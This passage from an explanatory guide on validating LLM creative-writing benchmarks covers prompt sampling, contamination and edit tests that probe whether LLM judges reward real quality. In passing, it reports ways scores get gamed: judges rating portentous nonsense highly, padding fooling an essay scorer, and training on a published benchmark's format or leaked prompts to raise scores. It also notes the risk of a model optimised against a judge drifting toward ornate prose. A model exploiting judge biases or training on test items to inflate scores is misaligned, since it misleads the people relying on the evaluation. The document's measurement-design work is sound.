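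- **Length.** The judges reward longer stories. Padding a story without adding anything to it would then raise its rating.
- **Ornate style.** The judges reward metaphors and rare words. Rewriting a plain story in fancier language, with the same plot, would raise its originality rating as well as its craft rating.
- **General capability.** Stronger models make fewer mistakes and follow instructions better, and the judges notice little else. The ranking would then match one based on mathematics and programming about as well as it matches readers' opinions of the stories.
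- **Resemblance to the judge's own prose.** Each judge prefers writing like its own. Models from the judge's developer would gain places under that judge and lose them under the other.

The second judge is there mainly to reveal a preference that only one judge has. But both judges were trained on much of the same text, so they may prefer the same kind of sentence, and their agreement would then look like evidence of quality.

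## Choosing the writing tasks

The example benchmark's score is meant to represent skill at writing original English stories of up to 300 words, but the benchmark has only 40 prompts. Content evidence supports treating those prompts as a fair sample of all the writing tasks the claim covers. The designer can gather most of this evidence before testing any models.

### Marking out the domain

Messick started with the boundaries of the domain, meaning which knowledge and skills the tasks should bring out. Testers find these boundaries by analyzing a job, a set of tasks or a school curriculum, or by working from a theory of the subject. Very short fiction has no job description or syllabus, so the designer has to write down the limits on form, length, genre, language and readers. The interpretation and use statement already sets all of these except genre.

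Other researchers have drawn up long lists of kinds of writing. *WritingBench*, a general writing benchmark, has 6 domains and 100 subdomains. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) uses paired texts that span 51 genres and 8 domains, including poetry, scriptwriting, humor and promotional writing. The example benchmark falls mostly within one of those domains, fictional narrative, and its 40 prompts are too few to cover 51 genres. Its designer therefore makes a shorter list by sorting 400 published stories of under 300 words into eight genres, then divides the prompts among the genres in the same proportions as the stories.

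Five writers of short fiction then review the prompts without seeing the designer's genre labels. They mark any prompt that wouldn't lead to a story in the domain, sort the rest by genre, and list anything the set is missing. If three of the five file a "crime" prompt under horror, the designer rewrites it. Critics of content validity complained that expert approval is subjective, but blind sorting at least lets the designer compare the writers' genre labels with the intended ones.

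The designer also has to define failure in advance. Freiesleben, in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, writes that content validity requires a good statistical sample and theoretical reasons for the choice of tasks and for what counts as an error. A 310-word story that is over the word limit could be disqualified, lose a point or pass, and each rule gives the limit a different weight in the score.

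### Relevant prompts can still be a bad sample

A benchmark can be unrepresentative even if every prompt in it is relevant. Shaw and Crisp cite Guion's 1977 conditions for generalizing from a sample of tasks to a domain. The observed performances must represent all the tasks in the domain, and the sample must be large enough to control sampling error.

*Representative* refers to how many tasks each genre has, as well as which genres are included. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), 60 of the 160 story tasks are comedy, and five other genres have 20 each. The study compares two ways of giving a model the same task, so the mix does little harm there, but in a ranking of models it could change which one wins. Suppose one model averages 8 outside comedy and 4 in comedy, while another averages 7 in every genre. The first model loses with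 6.5 if scores are averaged over all 160 tasks, but wins with 7.3 if each genre has equal weight.

Many benchmarks rely at least partly on convenience sampling, which means taking whatever tasks are at hand. *Measuring what Matters* reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 27% did this, according to the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026). A forum's archive of prompts, for example, overrepresents the kinds of prompts its members like.

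### Three published designs

**User-submitted prompts.** Arena's visitors type their own requests, so its creative-writing ranking covers real requests, including some no designer would think of. The mix of tasks depends on what those visitors ask for, and finding the share of votes that concerns short stories, song lyrics or wedding toasts requires sorting the prompts afterwards. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, a dataset of such votes from across Arena, comes with a warning that different pairs of models almost never receive the same prompt. Over many votes, the effects of which prompts each pair happened to receive should mostly even out. The effects of a change in what visitors ask for would not, and could move the ranking even if no model changed.

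Arena's tasks are highly relevant to a company whose customers resemble Arena's visitors. They provide weaker evidence for a claim about short fiction, because a model's lead might come from other kinds of writing, such as toasts. Open requests can also reward general knowledge and skill at interpreting complicated instructions. Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026), in *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, found that Arena's creative-writing scores track general capability more closely than scores from the other two benchmarks described here do.

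EQ-Bench Creative Writing v3 uses a small curated set of 32 prompts, and each model answers every prompt three times. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) lists humor, romance and unusual perspectives among the prompts' subjects, and Schapiro and colleagues add spatial awareness. According to the benchmark's documentation, quoted in the Japanese guide *Creative Writing v3ってなんだ?*, version 3 exists because the judge could no longer distinguish the strongest models on version 2. The new prompts are therefore aimed at "deliberately exposing weaknesses".

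Hard prompts separate good models well, but they make the score a poor estimate of ordinary performance. A model that writes good domestic drama and bad jokes will look worse on this benchmark than it would to most of its users. The prompts are all in English, and EQ-Bench tests long-form writing separately. The guide quotes a warning that models tuned for roleplay tend to score poorly because they write more casual, conversational prose.

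Messick wanted designers to understand which sources of difficulty belong to the construct. Romance is hard because feelings are hard to write about, and that difficulty is clearly relevant to creative writing. The relevance of spatial awareness is more doubtful. Writers need some of it, since a fight scene fails if readers lose track of who is holding the knife, but a prompt that depends heavily on positions and movements may test spatial reasoning more than writing.

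**Briefs with required elements.** In the first version of Mazur's benchmark, as Epoch AI describes it, each model wrote 500 stories of roughly 400–500 words. Each story had to use ten randomly chosen elements. Some shape the plot, such as an action and a motivation, and others shape the telling, such as a tone. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version that asks for 600–800 words. The current version, which uses pairwise comparisons, still requires the ten elements.

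Shared elements make the stories easy to compare, and choosing them at random produces far more varied subjects than 32 fixed prompts do. The design leaves out stories whose writer chose the subject and stories that work because they contain very little. In a story of 400–500 words, the writer has to introduce a new element every 40 or 50 words, so skill at fitting them in will help a model whether or not its stories are good.

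The choice of benchmark can change what a developer concludes. Motwani and colleagues used two methods to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, to write better. The two resulting models scored almost the same on Mazur's benchmark, at 80.3 and 80.9. On FictionBench, which compares stories in pairs, they beat the untrained model 57.5% and 73.9% of the time. Either the tasks or the scoring could explain the disagreement, since Motwani and colleagues graded the stories for Mazur's benchmark but compared them directly for FictionBench.

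### Are ten required elements part of creativity?

The scoring rule that Motwani and colleagues used for Mazur's benchmark shows how much depends on the answer. Eight questions about the story as a whole, one of them on originality, carry 60% of the weight. Ten questions about how well the story incorporates each element carry 40%. If a story gets the same grade *a* on all eight general questions and *b* on all ten element questions, its score is

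(0.6√a + 0.4√b)²

A story that scores 9 on all the general criteria and 4 on the elements gets 6.76 overall, less than the 7.00 for a story that scores 7 throughout. A plain weighted average would have given both stories 7.0, but the square roots lower the uneven story's score. Originality has a weight of 7.5%, less than a fifth of the weight on the elements.

Under Messick's rule, whether that is a fault depends on "how compelling the evidence and arguments are" that a source of variance belongs to the construct the designer has argued for. The elements should affect a score for skill at writing to a brief, but not a score for free invention. The example benchmark falls between the two because its definition of "original" includes being appropriate to the prompt.

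There is a good argument that constraints reveal creativity, because Jackson and Messick's criterion of transformation concerns overcoming limits that others accept. If an umbrella is required, a story that makes it the murder weapon uses the constraint better than one that leaves it standing in the hall. Mazur's questions about whether each element is an organic part of the story are aimed at this better kind of use.

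Random elements in a brief can make it easier to write something original. A brief that combines a beekeeper, a broken elevator and a vow of silence supplies an unusual premise, so part of the story's originality comes from the random generator. Messick warned that the contextual clues in realistic tasks may make them easier or harder for reasons irrelevant to the skill being tested.

The better of the two training methods in *Rubric Curriculum RL* produced particularly strong gains on the element questions, but human judgments suggest that it improved more than the model's ability to follow briefs. Three annotators compared 500 pairs of texts on prompts from several sources. They preferred the trained model to the original 65.0% of the time for following instructions and 66.5% of the time for creativity. These results don't establish that the two qualities are one skill, because the same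 annotators judged both on the same pairs and may have favored a generally better story on both.

A direct test would give models the same ten premises three times, with zero, three and ten required elements. Readers who don't know the requirements would rate the stories for originality. If the models rank in the same order each time, the required elements do little to weaken a claim about originality. If the order changes, and the models that fall in the ranking are the ones that do badly on a separate test of following instructions, the elements add construct-irrelevant variance.

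Removing every requirement would cause a different problem. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), on the use of language models in psychology, notes that a vague prompt leaves a model to guess what the researcher wants, while an overly specific one may instead measure how well the model follows instructions. For example, "Write something creative" might get a poem from one model and a joke from another. The designer of the example benchmark gives each prompt a premise and at most one further requirement, and reports violations of the word limit separately from the score.

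### Settings that change the task

Two benchmarks can use identical prompts and still set different tasks, most familiarly because they use different temperatures. A model gives each candidate for the next word a number *z*, and its chance of choosing that word is proportional to e^(z/T), where T is the temperature. If two candidates have chances of 80% and 20% at a temperature of 1, the less likely word falls to about 12% at 0.7, the temperature EQ-Bench uses. EQ-Bench also sets min_p to 0.1, which rules out any word less than a tenth as likely as the most likely word. These settings reduce both the risk of nonsense and the chance of a surprising word. A single temperature may suit some models better than others, so the designer should rerun a few models at other settings and see whether their order changes.

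**Length limits** can keep a benchmark from measuring part of the construct. For its head-to-head comparisons, EQ-Bench cuts every text to 4,000 characters, or about 700 English words, and tells the judge not to penalize the cut. This stops longer texts from winning because of their length. It also removes roughly the last third of a 1,000-word story, so the comparison can't measure how well the story ends. The example benchmark avoids this by asking for complete stories of at most 300 words.

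A **system prompt**, the standing instructions a developer places before the user's request, can also change how a model writes. Schapiro and colleagues note that researchers have tried to raise models' scores on word-association tests by telling the models to act as famous creative people. The example benchmark uses no system prompt, so a storytelling app that tells its model to be warm and brief would get different writing from what the leaderboard ranks.

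The **number of attempts** also matters. Motwani and colleagues had Qwen3 models write several stories for a prompt, compare them in pairs and keep the one with the most wins. GPT-5.2 then judged the selected stories against single attempts. Selection helped with as few as two drafts and helped more as the number grew, and the larger model gained more than the smaller one. A benchmark that allows selection therefore measures judgment as well as writing, and may widen the gap between two models. Revising in conversation is a different task from selecting among drafts, and a designer who wants to make claims about it could copy the matched pairs in *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing*, where each model receives the same requirements once all together and once in pieces.

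### Prompts that models have seen before

Contamination means that test material was in a model's training data. Freiesleben lists independence between the test and the test-takers among the basic statistical conditions for a benchmark. A leaked prompt does less damage in fiction than in mathematics because it has no correct answer to memorize, but leaked stories are more serious. EQ-Bench publishes its prompts, along with a file of past runs that anyone needs to compute a comparable rating. A developer could train a model on successful responses to the same 32 prompts, either deliberately or by accident when collecting text from the web. Psychological tests can leak too, and Schapiro and colleagues cite evidence of this for the Alternative Uses Test, which asks for unusual uses of everyday objects.

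Using new prompts makes it harder to train a model on the exact tasks in a benchmark. Arena gets new prompts from its visitors, and Mazur's benchmark builds each brief from ten random elements, so exact repetition is unlikely. With only 20 options for each element, there would be about ten trillion possible briefs. A developer can still train a model on the format, which improves its scores on that kind of brief without improving its other writing.

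The designer of the example benchmark writes a second set of 40 prompts with the same mix of genres and keeps it private. Suppose Model A gets 7.4 on the public prompts and 6.9 on the private ones, while Model B gets 7.1 and 7.0. If most other models also fall by about 0.1, the private set is slightly harder. The remaining 0.4 of A's drop could come from contamination or chance, and the designer has to rule out chance before blaming contamination. Outsiders can't check whether hidden prompts cover the domain, so the designer publishes each private set when a new one replaces it.

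### What an English benchmark misses

*Evaluating the Creativity of LLMs in Persian Literary Text Generation* (Tourajmehr, Modarres and Yaghoobzadeh, 2025) introduces a Persian test because most earlier work concerned English. Its dataset contains 4,371 short texts by native speakers, averaging 26 words, on 20 topics ranging from love to Nowruz, the Persian New Year. Many are single literary sentences, often built around a figure of speech such as a metaphor. An English flash-fiction benchmark would not test this form even if its 40 prompts were translated into Persian.

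The scoring criteria didn't transfer directly either. The Torrance test of creative thinking measures fluency by counting ideas. Tourajmehr and colleagues argued that counting ideas would be ambiguous and culturally biased, because Persian writers often convey ideas implicitly within one sentence. They redefined fluency as correct grammar, naturalness to a native speaker, and suitability for literature or conversation, so their fluency scores aren't comparable to Torrance fluency scores.

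GPT-4o seemed adequate as a judge of machine-written Persian but failed on native writing. For fluency, its agreement with the average of two human raters, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.63 on sentences written by a model and −0.26 on sentences written by people. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.39 on the human sentences, where the two raters agreed with each other at only 0.42. A designer who tested GPT-4o only on machine-written sentences would have missed its failure.

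The Persian test also has gaps. When Tourajmehr and colleagues compared models, they asked for single sentences about love, longing, friendship, hope and despair. All five themes would suit an English test equally well, and the comparison no longer included Nowruz. A high score is evidence that a model can write a good Persian sentence about longing, but gives little evidence of how the model would handle a Persian story or a subject rooted in Iranian life.

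### What the 40 prompts cover

After the writers' review, the example benchmark has the following coverage. The counts and gaps are invented, like the benchmark.

| Genre | Published stories sorted | Prompts | Stories per model | What the prompts miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realist | 120 | 12 | 36 | Child narrators |
| Science fiction | 60 | 6 | 18 | Settings far from Earth |
| Fantasy and fairy tale | 60 | 6 | 18 | Folklore from outside Europe |
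| Horror | 50 | 5 | 15 | Horror without the supernatural |
| Comedy | 50 | 5 | 15 | Satire |
| Crime | 30 | 3 | 9 | Stories told by the culprit |
| Historical | 20 | 2 | 6 | Anything before 1800 |
| Romance | 10 | 1 | 3 | Every situation except a reunion |
| **Total** | **400** | **40** | **120** | |

The proportions support an overall score for very short English fiction but not a ranking for each genre, because a model's romance score would be based on three stories about a reunion. Refusals can also change the sample. If a model declines two of the five horror prompts, its average covers different tasks from the other models' averages, so the designer has to publish the number of refusals beside the score.

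The designer can't claim that a high-scoring model writes good poems, scripts or children's stories, or that it writes well in Persian. The designer also can't claim that the model's work is varied, because the judges rate each story alone. A model could give every lighthouse keeper the same dead wife without lowering its score. This kind of repetition does occur. When Schapiro and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 for lists of nouns as different from each other as possible, "quasar" appeared in 39 of its 40 lists.

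The most awkward gap is that the designer took the mix of genres from published stories, while the ranking's intended users may ask a model for things that no magazine prints, such as a birthday story starring the family dog. The designer would have to collect such requests and score the models on them before advising the owner of a family-story app which model to buy.

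## Testing whether the scorer responds to the writing's quality

Well-chosen prompts don't make a benchmark valid if the judges rate the stories for the wrong reasons. The substantive aspect of validity covers evidence that the intended processes produce the scores. In *Validity and Washback in Language Testing*, Messick added that the processes that matter in a performance assessment are the ones the scoring captures, rather than the ones that went into the performance. A model may plan a whole plot before it writes the first sentence, but the planning affects the score only if it changes the story in a way the scorer responds to.

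An automated benchmark therefore has two processes to examine, the writer's and the scorer's. Private prompts and searches for copied stories help to check the writer's. The scorer's matters because a 9 for originality could come from an unusual idea or from unusual words. If the scorer is a formula, such as NC-Bench's test of sentence openings, anyone can read the rule. An LLM judge has no such rule, so the designer has to edit stories and see which edits change the ratings.

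Reading the judge's own explanations would be much less work. Some models write out their reasoning before giving a rating, much as a person does in a think-aloud protocol. In *What is Good?*, Moëll (2026) found that this reasoning can be a poor guide to what moves the rating. The reasoning model DeepSeek R1 rated 30 texts that ranged from novels by Toni Morrison and Virginia Woolf to posts on the forum 4chan. Its written reasoning often praised the precise vocabulary of the best texts. But when Moëll swapped distinctive words for common ones in five famous passages, turning "spiteful" into "mean" and "venom" into "anger", the ratings fell by an average of only 0.41 points out of 10. A designer who relied on the explanations would have overestimated the effect of word choice.

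### Attacking an essay scorer

In *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers and colleagues (2001) told writing experts how ETS's essay-scoring program, e-rater, worked and invited them to write essays that it would score too high or too low. Two trained readers scored the same essays, and the gap between their scores and e-rater's measured how well each attempt had worked. The experts were better at getting scores that were too high than scores that were too low. One wrote a few paragraphs, repeated them dozens of times and received the top score. E-rater agreed well with human readers on ordinary essays because the features it counted usually accompany good writing, but that agreement could not show how it would score a bad essay with those features.

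### Edits that should change the score and edits that shouldn't

An edit test separates the features from the quality on purpose. The designer changes one thing in a text, has the scorer rate both versions, and compares the ratings. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, point out that earlier work on LLM judges had concentrated on edits that should make no difference, such as new formatting. A broken thermometer that always shows 20 degrees would pass that kind of test. They therefore measured two quantities:

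S = P(the verdict stays the same, given an edit that preserves the construct)

R = P(the verdict changes, given an edit that changes the construct)

S is called invariance and R is called sensitivity. A judge that gives every story a 7 has an S of 1 and an R of 0, while a judge that changes its score after every edit has an S of 0 and an R of 1. Both judges are useless, and both average 0.5, so a single combined figure would not distinguish them.

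S and R are independent, so no amount of evidence about S limits the possible values of R. For any two numbers *s* and *r* between 0 and 1, the proof constructs a judge that keeps its verdict with probability *s* after a preserving edit and switches it with probability *r* after a changing edit. This is possible because no edit belongs to both groups. Nobody would build such a judge, but the proof only requires that one could exist.

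In practice, a judge's sensitivity and stability trade off through the cutoff for what counts as a change. If a designer counts a difference of half a point, the judge will appear more sensitive and less stable than if the designer counts only differences of two points. To deal with this, Chen and colleagues had each judge give a graded score, applied their own cutoff, and compared the judges at cutoffs where S was at least 0.90.

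The same edit can belong to either group, depending on what the judge is supposed to rate. Rewriting a story in stiff, formal English shouldn't change its originality rating, because the idea stays the same, but it may well lower its rating for craft. The size of an edit doesn't determine its group either. Renaming every character changes dozens of words and usually does no harm, while deleting "not" from the last line can ruin the story.

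### Stable judges that miss real changes

Chen and colleagues tested overclaiming in scientific statements, not fiction. They started with sentences that claimed no more than the evidence supported and had a language model make one small change to each. Some changes made the claim too broad, for example by extending a finding about one river basin to all basins. Others made it sound too certain, by removing "may" or adding "substantially". There were also neutral changes, which altered the formatting, the register or the order of clauses.

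Three people then compared the two versions of each sentence without knowing which was the original, and decided whether either one claimed more than the evidence allowed. The researchers used people because a model might miss the same errors as the judges, and then the test would show only that two models agreed. Of 478 pairs, 246 with damaging edits and 96 with neutral edits passed this check.

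Seven LLM judges kept their verdicts after about 19 in 20 harmless edits (average S = 0.945), but changed them after fewer than a third of the edits that made a claim excessive (average R = 0.319). Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest R, 0.561. Llama 4 Scout had the lowest R, 0.093, but tied for the highest S, 0.979, so a designer who tested only for stability could have picked the least sensitive judge. All seven were better at detecting claims that covered too much than claims that were too certain. Removing a hedge such as "may" changed the verdict only 21% of the time.

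Most of these judges were small, cheap models, and stronger ones might do better. The judges did respond to damage, changing their verdicts about six times as often after a damaging edit as after a neutral one. But the annotators couldn't agree on whether padding a sentence or adding an explanatory phrase was harmless, so the researchers dropped both kinds of edit. The S of 0.945 is therefore no evidence about length bias, one of the biases that designers of story benchmarks most need to rule out.

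Checking the judge against human votes can't replace these tests, because a program can match many of the votes without understanding the texts. Chen and colleagues also built a program that used only features such as length, punctuation and short strings of characters. It matched 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a set of comparisons between chatbot answers, so a judge that matched 70% would do only slightly better. The designers of RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, tried to control for length by ensuring that the preferred answer was not systematically longer. In the released data, however, choosing the shorter answer was right 59.7% of the time, so the control had reversed the bias. LitBench avoids this error by balancing its pairs for length.

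### What damages a story's rating

Fiction is harder to edit in this way because no outside evidence can settle whether a sentence claims too much. Moëll nevertheless began testing sensitivity. The five passages came from novels by Morrison, Woolf, Gabriel García Márquez, F. Scott Fitzgerald and George Orwell. Each passage had six damaged versions, which DeepSeek R1 rated five times and QwQ, a reasoning model from the Chinese developer Qwen, rated once.

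| Damage | Average fall, DeepSeek R1 | Average fall, QwQ |
|---|---|---|
| Plainer vocabulary | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Less imagery | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Uniform rhythm | 1.99 | 1.20 |
| Generic voice | 2.34 | 4.50 |
| Simpler sentence structure | 2.78 | 3.20 |
| All of these together | 5.64 | 3.80 |

The effects varied widely between authors. With DeepSeek, rewriting the passage in a neutral voice lowered Woolf's rating by 5.7 points but Orwell's by only 0.4, and breaking up Fitzgerald's sentences lowered his by 6.2. A designer who tested a judge only on Orwell might therefore conclude that it ignored voice, when a test only on Woolf might suggest that it rated almost nothing else. Oddly, a generic voice lowered QwQ's ratings more than all the types of damage applied together. This may be due to chance or the missing passage, since there was only one run and the voice average covers only four of the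 passages.

These results show that the judges respond to something in the prose, but they don't give an R comparable to the one for scientific claims, because no readers checked how much each edit harmed the passage. Readers might not much mind "mean" in place of "spiteful" either. Moëll also made no neutral edits. A harmless rewrite might lower the score by 0.4 points too, in which case the drop for plainer vocabulary wouldn't be evidence of sensitivity.

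The scorer may also be responding to the fame of the passages. In the set of 30 texts, DeepSeek identified the author or the work in its reasoning six times, always among the novels and the best journalism. If the model recognizes Morrison from the plot, it may give the passage credit for being by Morrison even after the vocabulary has changed. Moëll tried to check this with imitations of five novelists on new subjects, which DeepSeek rated 1.5 points lower than the originals on average. But an imitation of Woolf is probably also worse than Woolf, so the gap can't be attributed to recognition alone. Testing with unpublished stories would avoid the problem, and a benchmark has thousands of them.

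### Nonsense with literary vocabulary

A judge may be sensitive to damage and still give high ratings to texts unlike any ordinary story. Christoph Heilig, an academic at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, looked for such texts in an experiment described in The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*. He began with three plain sentences about a man walking down a street in the rain and seeing a surveillance camera. He then made increasingly far-fetched versions by adding words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon, and asked OpenAI's models to rate each version's literary quality out of 10. One of the most extreme versions included "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum".

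The models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, consistently rated nonsense above the plain text, even with reasoning turned on. E-rater failed in the same way when it rewarded repetition, which makes essays longer, because long essays are often good. LLM judges may reward rare, portentous words because these are common in ambitious prose.

This result does not necessarily contradict the small effect of vocabulary in Moëll's experiment, because the two experiments used different models and changed the text in very different ways. Replacing a few words in a passage from *Beloved* leaves the sentences and the story intact, while Heilig's extreme versions discard both and heap up imagery. Both results would be consistent with a judge that gives little credit for the exact word in a good sentence but a lot for many literary-sounding words packed together.

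Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at the University of Cambridge who was not involved in the research, told the news agency AFP that it wasn't clear people were very different. The objection is fair, and anyone who claims that a benchmark reflects the taste of regular readers of short fiction needs to answer it by giving those readers the same texts. The eschaton's high rating would correctly predict their taste if they also preferred it, but would be an error if they preferred the man in the rain.

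Heilig had published a similar experiment in August 2025, and later noticed that GPT called some of his test phrases a "literary experiment". He took this as a sign that somebody at OpenAI had seen the phrases and changed the chatbot to recognize them. The phrases could also have entered the training data after he published them. Either way, a model can pass a published test by recognizing its wording, so a designer should write new edits for each round and keep them private until the round ends.

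### What the judge is told about the author

The cleanest neutral edit changes only who is said to have written the story. In *Machines Prefer Humans as Literary Authors*, Rospocher, Salgaro and Rebora (2026) gave four models three Italian stories that ChatGPT 4 had written in the style of Roald Dahl. They told the models that each story was by a person, by an AI, or by the two together. The models filled in a questionnaire that asked, among other things, how beautiful or boring the story was and whether it could win a literary prize. The study collected 100 completed questionnaires for each combination of story, label and model, or 3,600 in total.

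The models rated the same stories higher when the label named a human author or a collaboration than when it named an AI. AI wrote the stories, so the accurate label lowered the ratings. The 3,600 questionnaires make the averages precise for these three stories, but they can't show how large the effect would be for other stories or styles. The models (ChatGPT 4, Gemini 2, Gemma 3 and LLaMA 3) are also much less capable than current ones.

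Literary scholars might object to calling the label irrelevant. *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) notes that the meaning of a literary work depends partly on who readers think wrote it and why. A war memoir, for instance, loses some of its meaning if readers learn that its author was never there. If a publisher wants to predict how readers will receive a book with a known author, the assessment should include the author's name. But the example benchmark compares short stories by machines, and its claim is about the text, so the label is construct-irrelevant.

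Most designers already hide the model's name from the judge, but the story itself can contain cues about its author. A model might end with "by" and an invented novelist's name, or open with a remark about being an AI. The designer should remove both before scoring. Telling the judge that every story comes from an AI would probably distort a ranking of models less than cues in only some stories, since it would lower all the ratings, but it would distort any comparison with human writers. Hiding the author doesn't make that comparison reliable either, because judges often favor machine-written stories even without a label.

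### Does quality cause the score?

Edit tests are especially relevant to an account of validity that competes with Messick's. In *The Concept of Validity* (2004), Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden argued that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. On this view, validity is a fact about the test that doesn't depend on whether anyone has evidence for it or on the consequences of using the scores.

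A correlation between a judge's ratings and readers' ratings can't establish the causal condition, because both might depend on something else, such as length. An edit test, which compares a story's ratings before and after the designer deliberately makes it worse, comes much closer. The two versions share a prompt, a writer and nearly all their words, so if the rating falls more than it would by chance or after a neutral edit of similar size, the edit caused the fall. But the edit may have changed more than the story's quality. For example, a duller ending may also contain fewer rare words, which could be what lowered the rating. The designer therefore needs to test several kinds of damage with different side effects.

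Evidence that the scorer responds to a story's quality is enough for an editor who wants to choose the best of twelve stories, provided that quality in the eyes of a specified group of readers counts as a real attribute of a story. For a public ranking of models, a model's skill must also affect its stories, which must in turn affect the ratings. Editing stories tests only whether the stories affect the ratings. To test whether skill affects the stories, a developer could train one copy of a model on clichéd fiction, leave another copy unchanged, and check whether the first copy's scores fall.

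Even that wouldn't satisfy the condition that the attribute exists. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* argues that it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to possess an attribute such as reasoning, rather than behave in ways that resemble it. Researchers who study how models work internally have mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as adding numbers or representing the Golden Gate Bridge. One could define the skill as the behavior itself, but then the skill could no longer cause the behavior, and the causal account would lose what made it distinctive. The dispute has little practical effect for a benchmark designer at this stage, because Messick's account and the causal account both require evidence that the ratings respond to the quality of the writing, though they disagree about what else validity involves.

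### Edit tests for the example benchmark

The designer of the example benchmark picks 100 of the 2,400 stories, five from each model, and makes two versions of each story, one with neutral edits and one with damaging edits. To draft the edits, the designer uses a language model from a developer that supplied neither judge. The figures that follow are invented.

The neutral edits rename characters and places, change the spelling and paragraph breaks, reorder details in a description, or add a false byline crediting a prize-winning novelist. Half of the damaging edits harm the craft, for example by making a character react to news before hearing it. The other half keep the prose as close as possible to the original but replace an unusual idea with a common one, for example by changing a lighthouse keeper who rents out the dark between flashes into one who mourns a dead wife.

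The score's stated meaning refers to adults who regularly read short fiction, so three such readers judge whether each edit is neutral or damaging. They see the two versions in random order, without knowing which one was edited, and say whether either is more original and whether either is better written. A neutral edit enters the test only if at least two of the three see no difference in originality or in how well the story is written. A damaging edit enters only if at least two see the intended loss and at least two see no change in the other quality. The designer replaces any edit that fails. The readers don't judge changes to the byline, because these leave the story itself identical.

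Both judges then rate every version, and the designer averages their ratings. A neutral edit passes if the averages for originality and craft both stay within a point of the original's. A damaging edit passes only if the relevant average falls by at least a point. This second criterion is stricter than Chen and colleagues' R, which counts a change in either direction, because a judge that rates a story higher after it has been damaged should not get credit for noticing the edit.

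| Edit | Stories | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral: names | 25 | 24 |
| Neutral: spelling and paragraph breaks | 25 | 24 |
| Neutral: order of details | 25 | 23 |
| Neutral: false byline | 25 | 19 |
| Damaging: craft | 50 | 41 |
| Damaging: originality | 50 | 17 |

S is 90/100, or 0.90, and R is 58/100, or 0.58. The designer then has the judges rate the 100 original stories a second time. Four of the ratings change by a point or more, so chance could explain nearly all the failures for names, spelling and order of details. Chance can't easily explain the six failures out of 25 for bylines. Stripping bylines before scoring removes that problem and leaves an S of 71/75, or 0.95.

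A bigger problem is not visible in the overall R: the judges detected 82% of the damage to craft (95% confidence interval 69% to 90%) but only 34% of the lost ideas (22% to 48%). The designer also looks at the average fall in ratings, because a benchmark that averages over 120 stories can make use of changes smaller than a point. On average, damage to craft lowers the craft rating by 1.6 points, and replacing the story's unusual idea lowers the originality rating by 0.4.

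Two of the rival explanations from the interpretation and use statement, length and ornate language, need separate tests. Readers often disagree about whether padding or ornate language spoils a story, so neither edit is clearly neutral or damaging. The designer pads 40 stories while keeping them within the length limit, and the ratings rise by an average of 0.1 points, which makes length an unlikely explanation for the ranking. The designer then has another 40 stories rewritten from plain prose into fancier language, without changing the plot, and keeps only those that readers consider no more original than before. The craft rating rises by 0.3 points and the originality rating by 0.7.

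Fancy language therefore raises the originality rating more than losing an unusual idea lowers it. It also adds half a point to a story's overall rating, which is more than Model A's 0.3-point lead over Model B. If A writes more ornately than B, that could account for the entire lead. There is good evidence that the craft rating responds to differences readers can see, but not yet enough evidence that the originality rating measures originality.

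The designer could tell the judges to summarize each story's central idea before rating its originality, or give them published stories for comparison, since the definition of originality refers to published fiction. A revised judge must be tested on new edits, because a prompt adjusted until it passes the old ones may work only on those. Until a revised judge passes, the designer publishes the two ratings separately and marks the one for originality as provisional. Using the scores as a training reward would require a harder test, with texts written to get high ratings, because training would push a model toward the kind of prose that Heilig made by hand.

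## Combining ratings into a score and estimating its error

After the edit tests, the example benchmark has a craft rating that deserves some trust and an originality rating that is still provisional. Ranking the models requires one number per model, so the designer has to decide how to combine the two ratings. Under the structural aspect of validity, the rule for combining them should fit what people know about how the parts of the construct work together. Messick, following Loevinger, called this fit structural fidelity.

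### Averages, products and minimums

Suppose Model C writes original but clumsy stories, which get ratings of 9 for originality and 3 for craft, while Model D's stories get 6 for both.

| Rule | Model C (9 and 3) | Model D (6 and 6) | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 6 | 6 | A point of originality always makes up for a lost point of craft |
| Product | 27 | 36 | Weakness in one quality makes the other worth less |
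| Minimum | 3 | 6 | A story is only as good as its weaker quality |

The designer can't tell from the ratings alone which rule is right. According to the interpretation and use statement, the stories should be original and well crafted, which suggests a rule that requires both. To test this, the designer could show regular readers of short fiction pairs of stories, one that other readers rated 9 on one quality and 3 on the other, and one that they rated 6 on both, and ask which is better. If the readers split evenly, the average fits, but if they nearly always choose the balanced story, the product or the minimum fits better.

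Those two rules require stronger assumptions about the rating scale than the average does. Ranking stories by the product of their ratings depends on where the scale starts. Ratings of 10 and 2 have a product of 20, which is lower than the 25 from ratings of 5 and 5. Adding five points to every rating reverses the order even though the stories are the same, because 15 × 7 is 105 and 10 × 10 is 100. The minimum makes sense only if a 6 for craft is as good as a 6 for originality.

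The order of averaging and taking the minimum also matters. Suppose half of a model's stories score 9 for one quality and 3 for another, and the other half score the reverse. The model averages 6 for each quality, so taking the minimum of the averages gives 6. Taking each story's minimum before averaging gives 3, which better describes a model that has never written a story with both qualities.

A plain average can depend mostly on one rating if that rating varies more across models. If the models' craft ratings run from 5 to 9 and their originality ratings only from 6.8 to 7.2, the overall ranking will be almost identical to the ranking by craft, although the formula gives each rating half the weight. Publishing the two ratings separately, as the designer already does while the originality rating is provisional, lets users see this.

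### What win rates and Elo ratings assume

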